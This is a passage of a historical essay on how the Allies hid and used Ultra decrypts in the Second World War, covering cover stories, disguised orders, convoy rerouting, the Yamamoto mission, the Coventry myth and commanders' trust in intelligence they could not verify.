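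In Italy, staffs sometimes hid one true item among several possible ones. For example, the Allied command in the Mediterranean might know from Ultra that a certain division was about to join the Germans facing Fifth or Eighth Army, but have little other evidence to cite. It could point out that the Germans had lost many men there and would probably send reinforcements, and name five available divisions, including the right one. When a less secret source confirmed the move, it could drop the other four. Until then, the army's subordinates had to prepare for any of the five.

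Few non-recipients could object to the loss of detail, since they did not know about it. XXIV Corps, an American corps in the Pacific, could judge better because its commander and head of intelligence knew about Ultra. They wanted to see and evaluate all of it themselves, most strongly during three weeks when the corps was doing nearly all the fighting. The officer who handled Ultra for them reported that the corps would oppose any policy that made it depend on the "vaguer" version in an operational message. He thought, however, that an army in a larger theatre should easily be able to pass its corps what mattered in orders, as armies had done in Europe. The two views are compatible, because the regulations already made an exception for a corps fighting on its own.

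### Sending convoys round the U-boats

At sea, the Admiralty could act on Ultra by ordering a convoy to steer through certain positions, without mentioning the enemy. A change of course looked the same whether the reason was bad weather or a line of U-boats. The positions could be exact because they described only the convoy's own route and did not reveal the source. The convoy's commander did not need to know the reason for the order to carry it out. U-boat crews could not easily tell whether a convoy had avoided them or they had simply missed it.

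Hinsley's figures show how much this achieved in 1941, after Bletchley began to read naval Enigma with little delay. From March to June, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December they sank an average of 120,000 tons a month, and in November only 62,000. He cites a calculation that, allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea, the Allies saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships.

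Rerouting does not account for the whole fall. During these months Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. In November it temporarily withdrew its U-boats from the north Atlantic, so that month's figure is weak evidence about the effect of routes. Hinsley credits Ultra with the transfer as well, because Ultra had helped the British to sink so much Axis shipping in the Mediterranean. Nobody can verify the estimate of 350 ships, because it is a comparison with something that never happened. But the general conclusion seems safe, since British escorts were weak at the time and HistoryNet, a popular history site, finds that new technology, extra escorts and wider air cover cannot explain the drop.

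Rerouting convoys worked again for a while after Bletchley broke the new U-boat key in December 1942, and sinkings stayed low until the end of February 1943. By March, orders to change course still did not reveal their source, but the Germans had so many U-boats in the Atlantic that there was often no safe course to take.

The method also depended on obedience. HistoryNet describes a convoy of tankers carrying aviation fuel from Trinidad to the Mediterranean. Decrypts had shown a concentration of U-boats north of the Azores, so the Allies sent the convoy to the south. Its commander went north anyway, because his escorts needed to refuel and the weather was better there. He met the U-boats, and only two tankers reached port. It is tempting to blame secrecy, since he could see the weather and his fuel gauges but not the evidence for the route. But he had just served in the Admiralty section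 that routed convoys, and HistoryNet thinks he must have had some idea of why convoys changed course. The case therefore shows that an order without reasons can lose out to reasons that are visible on the spot, without proving that an explanation would have saved the ships. (Convoy PQ 17, in July 1942, had the opposite misfortune of obeying a bare order that was mistaken.)

### Positions that seemed to come from direction finding

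Warships hunting U-boats could not simply be given a new route, because they needed to know where the U-boats were. The US Navy gave its Atlantic commanders estimates of submarine positions and let them believe that these came from direction finding. This was a good disguise because U-boats constantly signalled to shore and everyone knew that the Allies took bearings on them. The Army's rule against naming precise places would have made the estimates useless, but direction finding produces positions, so the Navy could pass them on without revealing the source.

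USCIB claims that the Germans never got any hint of the truth and concluded that the Allies had new or much better devices for detecting submarines at long range. It adds that most of the US Navy also credited the success in the Atlantic to excellent direction finding. So the disguise misled most of the Navy about its own methods, and an officer planning for the next war could have drawn the wrong lesson from it.

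Presenting decrypts as fixes may also have hampered searches at the time, though USCIB does not discuss this. A fix gave a U-boat's position when it last transmitted, with some error in the bearings. A decrypt might instead give the position to which headquarters had ordered it. A captain who mistook an ordered position for a fix might start his search from the wrong assumption about where the submarine was going next. USCIB was arguing that the wartime regulations had been sound, so it had little reason to look for such cases.

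American submarines in the Pacific also received specific information. The Navy sent it in secure ciphers that only one or two officers on each boat could read, and often mixed in American slang to mislead eavesdroppers. The Navy could perhaps be this precise because a submarine, unlike a corps on land, did not have to pass the information on to subordinate units.

### Carentan, 12 and 13 June 1944

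On land, an army had to pass its disguised order down through several headquarters before the Germans acted. First US Army did this at Carentan, in Normandy, with little time to spare. Hinsley dates the decrypts that warned it of the German counter-attack to 12 June. Bletchley did not read the new German army keys regularly until 17 June, so the decrypts came from air force keys, which were used by German parachute units and by liaison officers between the army and the air force.

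General Omar Bradley, then commanding First Army, received Ultra. The 101st Airborne Division, which had just taken Carentan, did not, and neither did V Corps, which had the nearest tanks. Bradley ordered part of V Corps's 2nd Armored Division to Carentan. On the morning of 13 June the 17th SS Panzer Grenadier Division attacked and pushed the paratroopers back almost to the town. The tanks arrived that morning and joined an afternoon counter-attack that drove the Germans back.

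An order to send tanks to Carentan does not need to mention the enemy, and the crews lost little by not being told, because they could see the battle when they got there. V Corps also had other evidence that made the order plausible. It had taken prisoners from the SS division's reconnaissance battalion in the Forest of Cerisy, and had reports of German troops moving south of the front. An officer there who wondered why his tanks were being sent away could have found a sensible explanation without Ultra.

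The same evidence makes it harder to say how much Ultra contributed. Hinsley thinks the warning enabled First Army to repulse the attack, but he does not give the hour of the warning. The tanks reached the town after the Germans had attacked, so the paratroopers held on alone for several hours. The warning probably got the tanks there that day rather than later, but it did not give the defenders time to prepare. A commander with only the prisoners' statements might also have moved the tanks, though perhaps not so soon.

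### Mortain, 6 and 7 August 1944

At the end of July the Americans broke out of Normandy through a narrow gap near the coast at Avranches. Hitler decided late on 2 August to cut them off by attacking westwards through Mortain with armoured divisions. Historians' estimates of how much warning the Allies had range from several days to almost none.

The longest estimate of the warning Ultra gave before the German attack comes from Adair, Speer and colleagues (1983), in *The Battle of Mortain*, a study by students at the US Army's staff college. They write that decrypts of 3 August revealed Hitler's order to attack with at least four armoured divisions. Richard Overy writes that Ultra revealed the time of the attack and that Bradley was able to place forces in strongly fortified positions in its path. *The Mortain counterattack* (2013) quotes Overy's passage and disputes it, arguing that the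 information went out just before the Germans attacked, too late to move anyone.

Ralph Bennett, who served in Hut 3 during the war, based *ULTRA and the Allied Breakout in Normandy* almost entirely on the signals it sent. He found that at first neither Ultra nor any other source gave any hint of what the German movements meant. Between midday and midnight on 5 August, Hut 3 reported that the 2nd SS Panzer Division was leaving the line to assemble between Mortain and Sourdeval, and that other units were relieving the rest of the armour. In hindsight these movements were a sign of something serious, but a withdrawing army also moves its tanks.

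Definite news came on the evening of 6 August. The 2nd SS Panzer Division had asked for fighters to protect a night attack through Mortain, and Hut 3 passed this on about five hours later. According to the British official history, as quoted in the 2013 essay, one emergency signal about this attack was timed at 20:01. Another, at 00:11 on 7 August, reported a general attack by parts of five armoured divisions. The Germans had meant to start in the evening but were late, and accounts of when they moved range from just after midnight to about two in the morning.

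Bennett's dates deserve more weight than the claim about 3 August because he took them from the signals. The 2013 essay is right that the midnight signal was almost useless as a warning, but it goes too far, because its own source includes the 20:01 signal, which named Mortain. An army commander therefore had four to six hours' notice of an attack there, and perhaps a day and a half in which he might have suspected one.

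This was far less notice than in July, when the armoured Panzer Lehr Division moved across to attack the Americans west of St Lô. Bennett shows that Hut 3 reported the order to move within eight hours of its transmission. The Americans had at least 36 hours' notice of the division's arrival and four or five hours' notice of the attack, which failed and delayed them by only a day. Bennett thinks Bradley had time to take countermeasures but does not describe any.

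At Mortain, a warning had to go through many steps in the hours that remained. Signals went to Eisenhower, to Bradley, who by then commanded 12th Army Group, and to General Courtney Hodges, his successor at First Army. First Army's SLU had to decipher them by hand using one-time pads. Someone then had to take them to Hodges or his head of intelligence, and the staff had to write an order that left out the time and the place. The order had to pass in the dark through VII Corps and the 30th Infantry Division to the regiments and battalions. The 30th Division was still settling in, as it had taken over Mortain barely six hours before the Germans cut off one of its battalions on a hill east of the town.

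The division would have learned little even from a prompt order. Without the time and place, the order would only have warned of tanks from the east, and Bradley had already warned his commanders repeatedly about a counter-attack. Adair and colleagues suggest that Ultra may have been behind those warnings, but the narrow corridor at Avranches was an obvious target even without Ultra. They also attribute what success the Germans had largely to tactical surprise, which is hard to reconcile with their date of 3 August unless nothing specific reached the troops.

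Ultra was more useful to Bradley, who could read it himself. He kept two divisions within reach of Mortain in case the line gave way, and sent the rest of his forces on to surround the Germans. Bennett thinks Ultra almost certainly made him bolder. Ultra also supplied some of the targets for the aircraft that helped to stop the German tanks. Bennett could not establish whether Hodges used the evening's signals to change the defence of the town. The battalion on the hill held out for five days.

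## Giving the information a false origin

A disguised order leaves out the source, while cover supplies a false one, either through a story or through an event that the enemy can observe, such as a reconnaissance flight over a target the staff already knows about. Cover had to give the Germans, Italians and Japanese an explanation for their losses that did not involve their ciphers. It also had to give the Allies' own officials, sailors and airmen a reason to act that would do no harm if they talked about it or were captured.

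### Boniface and the agents who did not exist

The British first used a cover story on their own officials. In the early years of the war they circulated Bletchley's decrypts in London as the reports of secret agents, under a fictitious source called Boniface. John Tiltman, the codebreaker who told USCIB that some officials had guessed the truth, divided the readers into three groups. Those who knew the source used the reports properly, those who guessed it sometimes misused them, and the rest, whom he thought entirely unimaginative, threw them away as the "worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels".

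The officials who threw the reports away were the only ones who believed the cover story, and Tiltman was a little hard on them. A sensible official discounts what an agent says, because the agent may be mistaken, invent reports for money or work for the other side. A decrypt, however, is one German officer's own message to another. By giving the reports a false origin, the British also gave readers a good reason to distrust them.

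The British had dropped the practice by the end of 1943. USCIB thought they did so for political reasons, which it did not explain, rather than because the cover story had failed.

Within about a week of the German invasion in June 1941, Britain began sending Moscow summaries of what Ultra showed about German forces on the Eastern Front. In a 1993 talk at Cambridge, Hinsley said the cover story was that very senior German officers were slipping the news out through Switzerland, where the British had direct connections. This explained why the information was so good and came so quickly, and it gave the Soviets more reason to believe the reports than if Britain had attributed them to an ordinary agent.

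The British had a particular reason to hide the source from the Soviets. They knew from Enigma that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers, so anything that Soviet headquarters repeated by radio might reach Berlin. Churchill wanted to take the risk and send more, while the people responsible for Ultra resisted. Neither side knew that, around the time of the battle of Kursk in 1943, a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing decrypts to the Soviet embassy in London. Moscow was therefore getting some of the same intelligence twice, once with a false origin and once with the true one. Hinsley thinks the Soviets must have realised what the summaries were, but the British went on telling the story about Switzerland.

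### The rule on camouflaged action

A false story could protect a document, but when a commander acted on Ultra, the enemy saw the action and could ask what had prompted it. The European regulations of March 1944 therefore required him to camouflage the action, so that the enemy could not conclude that it was "based on Ultra Intelligence alone". The Allies did not have to hide that they had good intelligence, as long as every attack had another possible explanation. A commander could attack a specific land or sea target that he knew of from Ultra only after suitable reconnaissance. "Momentary tactical advantage" did not justify "any risk" to the source.

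Taken literally, the ban on any risk would have ended the use of Ultra, since any successful attack could make the enemy suspicious. In practice, the requirement for reconnaissance gave commanders a more definite rule to follow. The War Department's regulations for the Pacific and Asia, issued in July 1944, were looser in accepting "other suitable camouflage measures" as an alternative to reconnaissance. They were stricter about briefing pilots, who might be captured. The European rules specified which details staffs had to leave out of a briefing, while the Pacific rules also required them to attribute the information to another source whenever practicable.

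Commanders did not always want to wait for cover. American Ultra representatives found that their hardest job was stopping recipients from using the material directly. According to the NSA synthesis of their reports, any commander responsible for winning a battle would at times find the temptation "well-nigh irresistible". Daily reminders from the representative and periodic directives from above did not entirely solve the problem. One officer hung a poster in his Ultra room that reduced the regulations to five simple rules. A representative could check the written summaries that left a headquarters, but he could not listen to every order a general gave by telephone.

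### Sending an aircraft to look first

Early one morning, an American tactical air command received a signal that the Germans had a large concentration of vehicles in some woods near Marburg, in central Germany. The representative took it at once to the chief of staff and the head of intelligence, who ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles there, and the command redirected a squadron of fighter-bombers that was already flying nearby. By the end of the day, the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles, including tanks and armoured cars, though such claims were usually too high.

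Once the pilot had reported, nobody had to lie. The fighter-bombers attacked a target that an American had seen, and any German who had noticed the aircraft overhead could explain the attack. But after receiving the signal, the command had to wait for the pilot to return. At Marburg the vehicles were still there. If cloud had covered the woods, or the Germans had driven off at noon, the command would have had a correct report that it was not permitted to use.

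Air photographs and prisoner interrogations could serve the same purpose when there was more time. Before the US Third Army attacked the Siegfried Line, the fortifications on Germany's western border, its staff collected the positions of German battle headquarters from Ultra, then confirmed them exactly from photographs and interrogations. The Americans learned from German signals reporting the damage that the air attacks had succeeded.

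At sea, the reconnaissance often served other purposes besides hiding the source. In late March 1941, Bletchley read an Italian naval message that said "Today's the day minus three", and three days later another reporting that a battle fleet had sailed. The fleet had one battleship, eight cruisers and some destroyers, and its target was the convoys supplying British forces in Greece. According to *March 28, 1941. Battle of Cape Matapan*, a short popular account, the British sent a carefully directed reconnaissance aircraft to give the Italians a plausible explanation for how their fleet had been found. World War II Today names the pilot as Flight Lieutenant A. Lywood, who reported the fleet from a Sunderland flying boat based in Greece. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the British also moved their vulnerable convoys out of the area without alerting the Italians.

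Admiral Cunningham took the main fleet out of Alexandria on 27 March and won the battle the next day. Hinsley points out that a fleet in the Mediterranean needed notice because it might have to cover 750 or 1,000 miles to meet an enemy. The decrypts gave Cunningham that notice, but they did not tell him where the Italian ships were on the morning of the 28th. His official despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1947), shows that he depended on aircraft to find them, and that their reports were often confusing. Some reports left out positions, and Cunningham could not tell whether the aircraft had found a new force or one he already knew about. He held back his torpedo bombers, hoping to find out, but the aircraft lost touch with the enemy, and at 09:39 he ordered the attack without knowing. Later a flying boat reported two more battleships, although the Italians had only one at sea.

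Cover therefore took little extra effort at Matapan, since Cunningham would have needed the aircraft even if there had been nothing to hide. It was also complete. A newspaper report of April 1941, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, credits air reconnaissance with finding the Italians on the Friday morning. The despatch, published two years after the war, gives the same account of the day. Everything in it about the sightings may be true, but a reader in 1947 had no way of learning why the fleet was already at sea.

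### The ships that supplied Rommel

The British made this method standard procedure against the ships that carried fuel, ammunition and replacements to Rommel in North Africa. They learned what was sailing from decrypts of the Italian shipping cipher and some from Enigma. Their commanders, working from a small centre in Cairo and later in Algiers, might have to decide which five of seventeen ships to attack first. Before any attack, an aircraft or submarine had to sight the ship and report it by radio. The staff sent the crew where it would meet the ship without telling the crew why. The Germans and Italians intercepted the sighting report and concluded that the sighting had led to the attack.

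The crew did not know about Ultra, so it did not have to pretend when it reported the convoy. But the men were flying towards a defended convoy partly so that the enemy would overhear their report. Hinsley does not say how many were lost in this way, and it would be hard to separate those losses from the rest. Many of the flights would have been useful anyway, because a sailing plan does not show exactly where a ship is several hours after leaving port. Ultra may have reduced the danger to aircrews as a whole. Without it, the few aircraft on Malta would have had to search a large part of the Mediterranean for ships that might not be there.

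The British still sank many Axis ships under this procedure. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley put the Axis losses at 33 per cent of the cargo and 41 per cent of the fuel sent in the second half of August 1942, and 45 per cent of the cargo in October. In the Cambridge talk he said that the British sank 60 per cent of the shipping just before the battle of Alamein, which began on 23 October. The lecture's figures are probably more reliable, since he gave the 60 per cent figure while answering a question from the audience.

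According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians explained losses on this scale by deciding that the British had 400 submarines in use, when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when they had three aircraft. His numbers may describe one moment in a long campaign, but they show the kind of mistake that cover encouraged. The enemy correctly saw that the British were finding nearly everything, but assumed they did it by searching everywhere.

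This belief may also have harmed the British. At the end of 1941, the shipping losses led the Germans to strengthen their air forces in the Mediterranean and send U-boats there. These measures neutralised Malta, so the British could no longer make much use of the shipping decrypts. Hinsley does not connect the attacks on Malta with the German belief about its reconnaissance aircraft, and the Germans had good reasons to attack the island anyway. But blaming their losses on an imaginary air force there probably gave them another reason to bomb its airfields.

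### Bombing extra targets

Reconnaissance could explain how the Allies had found a target, but not always why they had suddenly decided to attack it. In March 1945 the German commander-in-chief in the west refused a request from one of his army groups for the whole output of two ammunition factories, explaining that they made all the medium field howitzer ammunition for the Western Front. The Allied air forces already knew about both factories, but had not realised their importance and had never attacked either. The Ultra representative at the US Ninth Air Force showed the decrypt to the director of operations, who decided at once to destroy the factories, and bombers did so within hours.

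A reconnaissance flight would have been poor cover here, because a photograph of a factory does not show that every other source of its product has gone. The Germans would have seen the Allies ignore two factories for years and then destroy both just after a senior commander had described their importance by radio. So the air force also bombed at least two similar targets nearby, which made the raids look like an attack on the district's industry.

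This was quick, which mattered in a war that was nearly over, but it sent some crews against targets that the air force would not otherwise have chosen that day. They presumably believed that their own target was the point of the raid. The synthesis does not record whether any of them failed to return, or who was in the buildings. The similar targets may have had some military value, and the air force might have bombed them eventually. Even so, this is a clearer case of risking men for a cover story than the flights over Rommel's convoys, because the extra bombing did not help destroy the two factories.

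### Crediting another source

A staff that wanted to inform people rather than attack something could attribute the information to an ordinary source, usually Y, prisoners or photographs. USCIB's list of methods also includes agents' reports, "authentic or 'manufactured'". For example, in January 1945 many German fighter units left the west to meet the Soviet offensive. Radio traffic showed that some airfields had gone quiet, and the Y staff at Ninth Air Force, guided as usual by Ultra, could say confidently which units had gone.

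Allied headquarters in the Mediterranean insisted that cover of this kind be genuine. A staff there could say that air photographs or a prisoner suggested a German division was moving only if such photographs or such a prisoner existed. The rule was sensible because other officers handled the same material and might have looked for a photograph that nobody had taken. It also limited the deception, since the reader received a true report and was mistaken only about how much weight his headquarters had put on it.

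The representatives needed cover for themselves as well. The one at IX Tactical Air Command set himself up as the resident expert on the German air force. The staff sent him all reports from ordinary sources on German aircraft and airfields, and he wrote articles on them for the daily intelligence report. This work gave others little reason to wonder what else he was reading.

### What the pilots who shot down Yamamoto knew

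On 14 April 1943, American stations intercepted a Japanese naval message that gave the timetable and the size of the fighter escort for a flight that Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, would make near the island of Bougainville four days later. Cox (2018), in *Operation Vengeance*, thinks Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, made the decision to attack, although accounts differ. Nimitz understood that killing Yamamoto might lead the Japanese to change their code, but he accepted the risk because he thought Japan had nobody of comparable ability to replace him.

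Nimitz and his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, made up a story for the pilots. According to HistoryNet, they said that Australian coastwatchers, who hid behind Japanese lines and reported by radio, had sent word from near Rabaul, where Yamamoto's flight would begin. The pilots learned only that their target was an important person. The story was weak because the fighters had to fly about 600 miles by an indirect route and meet Yamamoto's aircraft at a time and place their leader had calculated beforehand. A coastwatcher might see the aircraft leave but could not know its timetable in advance. Cox writes that the pilots soon worked out that the information came from intercepted messages.

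American fighters shot down Yamamoto's aircraft on 18 April and lost one pilot, Lieutenant Raymond Hine. Nimitz had asked for the operation to look "fortuitous", so over the next few weeks the Americans repeatedly sent the same type of fighter to the area. These flights covered more than 800 miles there and back, and their main purpose was to persuade the Japanese that the first had been a routine patrol.

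The pilots undid much of this work. On the way home one of them, Captain Thomas Lanphier, announced over an open radio channel that the target would not be dictating peace terms in the White House. Americans associated Yamamoto with a boast that he would do so. Within days the story was common knowledge on Guadalcanal. A few weeks later Lanphier and another pilot, Rex Barber, talked freely to an Associated Press reporter, who wrote that American intelligence had trailed Yamamoto for five days. The censors stopped the article. Admiral Halsey, who commanded in the South Pacific, raged at the two pilots. The Navy had recommended the mission's leader, Major John Mitchell, for the Medal of Honor, but gave him a lesser award out of anger at the talk.

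These pilots were in much the same position as the officials who had guessed the truth about Boniface. Nobody had briefed them on the real secret or made them sign anything, and they had little reason to protect a story they knew was false. A proper briefing might have helped, but it would have sent sixteen men who knew about the codebreaking over enemy territory, where the Japanese might have captured any of them. It probably would not have silenced everyone either, since General Patch talked about the operation at lunch in Washington. Perhaps the planners should have told the pilots after they landed, when they could no longer be captured on that mission but might begin to gossip.

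An American officer who questioned Japanese naval officers after the war found that they had suspected an ambush but had never seriously considered that the Americans might be reading their code. Before the flight, the staff officer responsible for the message had worried that the army's communications were unsafe and ordered that the message not go through them. It was sent through them anyway, but the Americans read the navy's version.

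### What the Germans blamed

The Germans were most suspicious about the Atlantic, where in 1941 the number of U-boats was rising while the number of convoys they sighted was falling. The British could not credit reconnaissance aircraft for this, because they were using Ultra to avoid the U-boats and the Germans simply found no convoys. They needed a different false story, so they told their airmen to say, if captured and interrogated, that Britain had a radar that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They also let captured U-boat men write home from prison camp, apparently so that their letters would carry the same rumour to Germany.

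According to Hinsley, the Germans held an inquiry into whether Enigma was safe. Their cipher experts reported that it was, and the inquiry settled on the radar as the explanation. Hinsley told this as an anecdote and simplified it, but it gives a fair idea of why the cover worked. The people best qualified to judge Enigma had already decided that nobody could read it regularly, so they found a far-fetched explanation more likely than the true one.

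The Italians were less confident than the Germans. They generally had a low opinion of cipher machines and used code books for most military traffic. They warned the Germans more than once that the Allies seemed to be reading German ciphers, but the Germans dismissed the warnings. The Italians had reason to prefer code books, since Bletchley could not read the new ones their army, navy and air force used after 1940, but did read the machine cipher they had adopted for shipping.

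Ultra also often showed the Allies what the enemy believed, an advantage few deceivers have. The American army groups kept maps of Allied forces as the Germans imagined them and used these to plan further deceptions. After the landings in southern France in August 1944, decrypts showed that the Germans had mistaken an American force far behind their lines for guerrillas, so the Americans kept its existence out of the newspapers. If a cover story began to fail, the Allies had a good chance of reading about it in the enemy's messages, at least until the enemy changed ciphers.

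### The claim that Churchill sacrificed Coventry

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers devastated Coventry, in the English Midlands. Many people believe that Churchill knew the target in advance and left the city undefended because a warning would have given Ultra away. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the claim to three books, by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. In the first of these, according to *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry*, Winterbotham wrote that the city's name appeared in a decrypt at 3 p.m. on the day of the raid, and that he telephoned it to one of Churchill's private secretaries.

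The story has lasted. A theatre in Coventry staged a play about it, and The Week's *Did Churchill sacrifice a city to protect a secret?* reports it as told by people at the top of the intelligence establishment. When the podcast Anglotopia (2025) interviewed the historian Chris Smith about the raid on its 85th anniversary, the host introduced the claim as a persistent myth.

Historians reject this claim because the decrypts did not name the target. Enigma messages read on 12 November showed that a major raid was coming and gave its code name, Moonlight Sonata, but contained no clue to where the bombers would go (International Churchill Society, 2013). Churchill also acted as if he expected them elsewhere. On the afternoon of the 14th, he was driving to the country when he opened a secret despatch that predicted a raid on London. Another International Churchill Society article records that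 he turned back at once to wait for it there.

The society exists to study and honour Churchill, and the BBC once remarked that its members would naturally defend him, but others without that interest agree with them. Peter Calvocoressi, who led the air section at Bletchley, contradicted Winterbotham. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley found no substance in claims that Ultra had helped at all against the night bombing of 1940. Winterbotham was relying on his memory of an afternoon more than thirty years earlier.

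Ghost Bombers, a website on the German air force, complains that later writers took the low estimate of Ultra's usefulness in 1940 from Hinsley's official history without checking it against the decrypts. That may be fair, and the British may have learned more about German bombers from Ultra that year than Hinsley allowed. The accusation against Churchill, however, depends on a decrypt having named Coventry before the raid, and the evidence for that is still Winterbotham's recollection.

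The choice Churchill faces in the story is also false. The rules on Ultra required a commander to arrange cover before he acted, and staffs did this in a few hours at Marburg and against the ammunition factories. If Churchill had known the target at three in the afternoon, he could have looked for a pretext to alert the city's guns and fire brigades. The Allies did accept smaller losses to protect Ultra. In the Mediterranean, the British had to let a supply ship sail on to Africa if no aircraft or submarine had sighted it.

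## Winning commanders' trust without showing them the evidence

Disguise and cover protected the source, but they did not make an officer believe the information. He usually had to decide without seeing the evidence. Even Ultra recipients read Hut 3's English signal, not the German message behind it. An officer might believe a warning because of how it read, because he trusted the man who brought it, or because the headquarters that sent it had been right before. The Royal Navy faced this problem in June 1940, when Bletchley could not yet read the German navy's ciphers.

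### The warnings before the loss of HMS Glorious

On the afternoon of 8 June 1940, the German battle cruisers Scharnhorst and Gneisenau caught the aircraft carrier HMS Glorious on her way home from Norway. In little more than two hours they sank her and her two escorting destroyers, and more than 1,500 men died.

Harry Hinsley, the future historian, was then 21 and had left Cambridge without finishing his degree to work in Bletchley's naval section. He practised traffic analysis, which means drawing conclusions from messages nobody can read, using the time and frequency of each transmission and sometimes its location, found by direction finding. According to Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley*, he noticed in May that the Germans were using new frequencies. He concluded that some of their ships were about to leave the Baltic for the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway,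 and told the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre, which did not warn the fleet.

The officers at the centre were in much the same position as later recipients of Ultra, although nobody had broken a cipher in this case. They knew where the reports came from but could not check them. In the official history, cited in a parliamentary debate on the sinking (Hansard, 1999), Hinsley found the centre's scepticism easy to understand, because traffic analysis was untested and gave only "broad and inferential clues". But he saw no good reason for refusing to send the fleet a qualified warning.

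Such a warning would have had few drawbacks. Glorious had no aircraft in the air, none ready on deck and no proper lookouts. A message that German heavy ships might be out would have given her captain a reason to launch a patrol, even if he put the chance of meeting them at one in ten. He might still not have launched one, since he was sailing home from an enemy coast and already had reasons to keep a good watch.

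The Ministry of Defence disputes that the Admiralty had a clear warning. In the 1999 debate, its minister argued that the last warning circulated in the Admiralty had linked the German ships with operations in the North Sea, nearly 1,000 miles south of where Glorious sank. A year later, in a written answer (Hansard, 2000), the ministry said it had found the daily intelligence summaries from the time, signed off by Hinsley. They recorded extra radio traffic in the western Baltic and attributed it to U-boats. Tam Dalyell, an MP whom Hinsley had taught, warned the House that Hinsley "was sometimes given to exaggeration".

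A letter that Alec Dakin, a colleague at Bletchley, wrote on 21 October 1940 is evidence to the contrary. Dakin named "the Glorious one, of course" among Hinsley's best reports, and thought it would convince any reader that there was something in the method. He was taking Hinsley's side in a quarrel with the Admiralty, and he did not describe the report's contents. But he was writing four months after the sinking to the head of his own section, who could have looked the report up. So Hinsley probably did send a warning that his colleagues connected with Glorious at the time, although it may have been vaguer than later accounts suggest. According to Bletchley Park's short biography, *Sir Francis Harry Hinsley*, he predicted in one warning on 7 June that the battle cruisers were about to leave the Baltic, but they had been at sea since 4 June.

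### How the Admiralty came to trust Hinsley

Soon after the sinking, the heads of the Operational Intelligence Centre asked Hinsley to come to London and explain his method. He had long hair and wore casual clothes among officers in spotless uniforms, and the junior officers he was supposed to teach did not take to him or his ideas. The method was hard to teach because it required hours of searching through unreadable messages, often for nothing.

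By October the Assistant Chief of the Naval Staff was letting Hinsley send signals to the fleets, but the centre's watchkeepers still resisted him. Dakin complained in a letter that they had never studied his reports and that every discussion had to start again from first principles. A message on its own might be about fog or the weather, but one linked to several others almost certainly meant something. Two days later Hinsley, who must have been hard to learn from, wrote his own letter blaming rivalry with Bletchley and "incapacity, pure and simple".

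Shortly before he died in 1998, Hinsley argued that the Admiralty's relations with his section "changed significantly after the disaster", and that this was the best evidence it had recognised its mistake. In the 1999 debate, the minister dismissed this as conjecture. The letters of October 1940 suggest that senior officers did change within a few months, but that the officers who handled the reports every day took longer.

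The senior officers had decided to trust Hinsley without learning traffic analysis themselves. Bletchley Park repeats a story that the Home Fleet once asked the Admiralty for the source of some information and was told "Hinsley". The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records that the navy called him "the Cardinal" and that he made several long visits to Admiral Tovey's flagship at Scapa Flow. During these visits, Tovey could ask him how sure he was and why.

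But that trust would have been hard to pass on to a successor. Hinsley's reputation also grew in the same years that Bletchley began to read naval Enigma, so nobody at Scapa Flow could easily tell how much of it came from good judgement and how much from better evidence.

### Facts from Hut 3, estimates from others

In 1940 Hinsley had asked the Admiralty to accept an inference, but Hut 3's Ultra signals to commands in the field mostly reported what a decrypt contained, such as an order for a division to move, and left the ministries and commands to estimate what the Germans intended. If the division moved and no attack followed, the signal had still been correct. A commander could therefore come to rely on Hut 3's signals without agreeing with anyone's theory about the enemy.

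Only one of the American Ultra representatives whose reports the NSA synthesis draws on objected to this practice, but some wanted more material because Hut 3 sent armies and tactical air commands only what concerned their own fronts. One air representative thought he would have worked with more confidence if he had known more about the general situation, but his junior colleague at the same command found the service "more than adequate".

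Even a factual report contained some judgement that the reader could not see. Hut 3 sometimes put a map reference into a signal without explaining whether it came from the German text or was an adviser's informed guess, so the representative did not know whether to accept it or test it against his knowledge of the ground. A British adviser once wrote that a fuel depot "disposed of" a certain quantity, meaning that it had that much available, and some Americans did not understand him. The synthesis treats these as minor complaints and praises Hut 3 for correcting most ambiguities before anyone at the commands noticed them.

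A series of accurate reports could also mislead. Shwedo (2000), in *XIX Tactical Air Command and Ultra*, a thesis on the air force that supported General George Patton's US Third Army, quotes an American report of May 1945 on this danger. Bletchley might decipher the order for an operation but never intercept the message that cancelled it. Only a reader who knew how the Germans worked would suspect the gap. In the Mediterranean, according to a visitor's report that USCIB reprints, an officer named Luard warned that Ultra could mislead an inexperienced man as often as it enlightened him. He made new officers work under him for some time before letting them receive it alone at a forward headquarters.

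### Fifteen to thirty minutes each morning

At most American commands, the recipients met the Ultra representative at a fixed time every morning, just before or after the ordinary intelligence briefing. He spoke for 15 to 30 minutes on the main items from the past 24 hours and sometimes added a special study. Recipients could come to his office later in the day to read the messages in detail and discuss them. He took urgent messages straight to the head of intelligence and less often to the commanding general.

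A few representatives found that they had to stage what the NSA synthesis calls a "show" to win and keep their recipients' interest, though the need faded as the recipients came to see Ultra's value. It is a little surprising that generals who knew the source needed this. Major Warrack Wallace, whom Bletchley sent to observe Third Army in August and September 1944, thought doubt was the intelligent reaction, because anyone who was not gullible would at first find Ultra "too good to be true" and need time to believe it was reliable.

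A commander's trust in Ultra could depend heavily on who delivered it, as Patton's case shows. In North Africa and Sicily, he had received Ultra in a one-page daily summary from a British unit he disliked. Remembering this, his head of intelligence, Oscar Koch, did not at first tell him in France that the army had an American Ultra representative, Melvin Helfers. When Patton found out, he asked why nobody had informed him, and Helfers was soon briefing him every day. Helfers was a regular army officer, and Harry Grove, who briefed on the German air force, had been a pilot in the First World War. Shwedo thinks these backgrounds gave both men immediate credibility.

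That may be so, though much of the evidence comes from Helfers and Grove themselves. Ultra was also far more plentiful in France in August 1944 than earlier. The form of the meetings probably helped too. Nobody interrupted the briefing, but afterwards the officers asked many questions. Patton thought aloud, asking the others what they would think of a particular move if the Germans did one thing or another.

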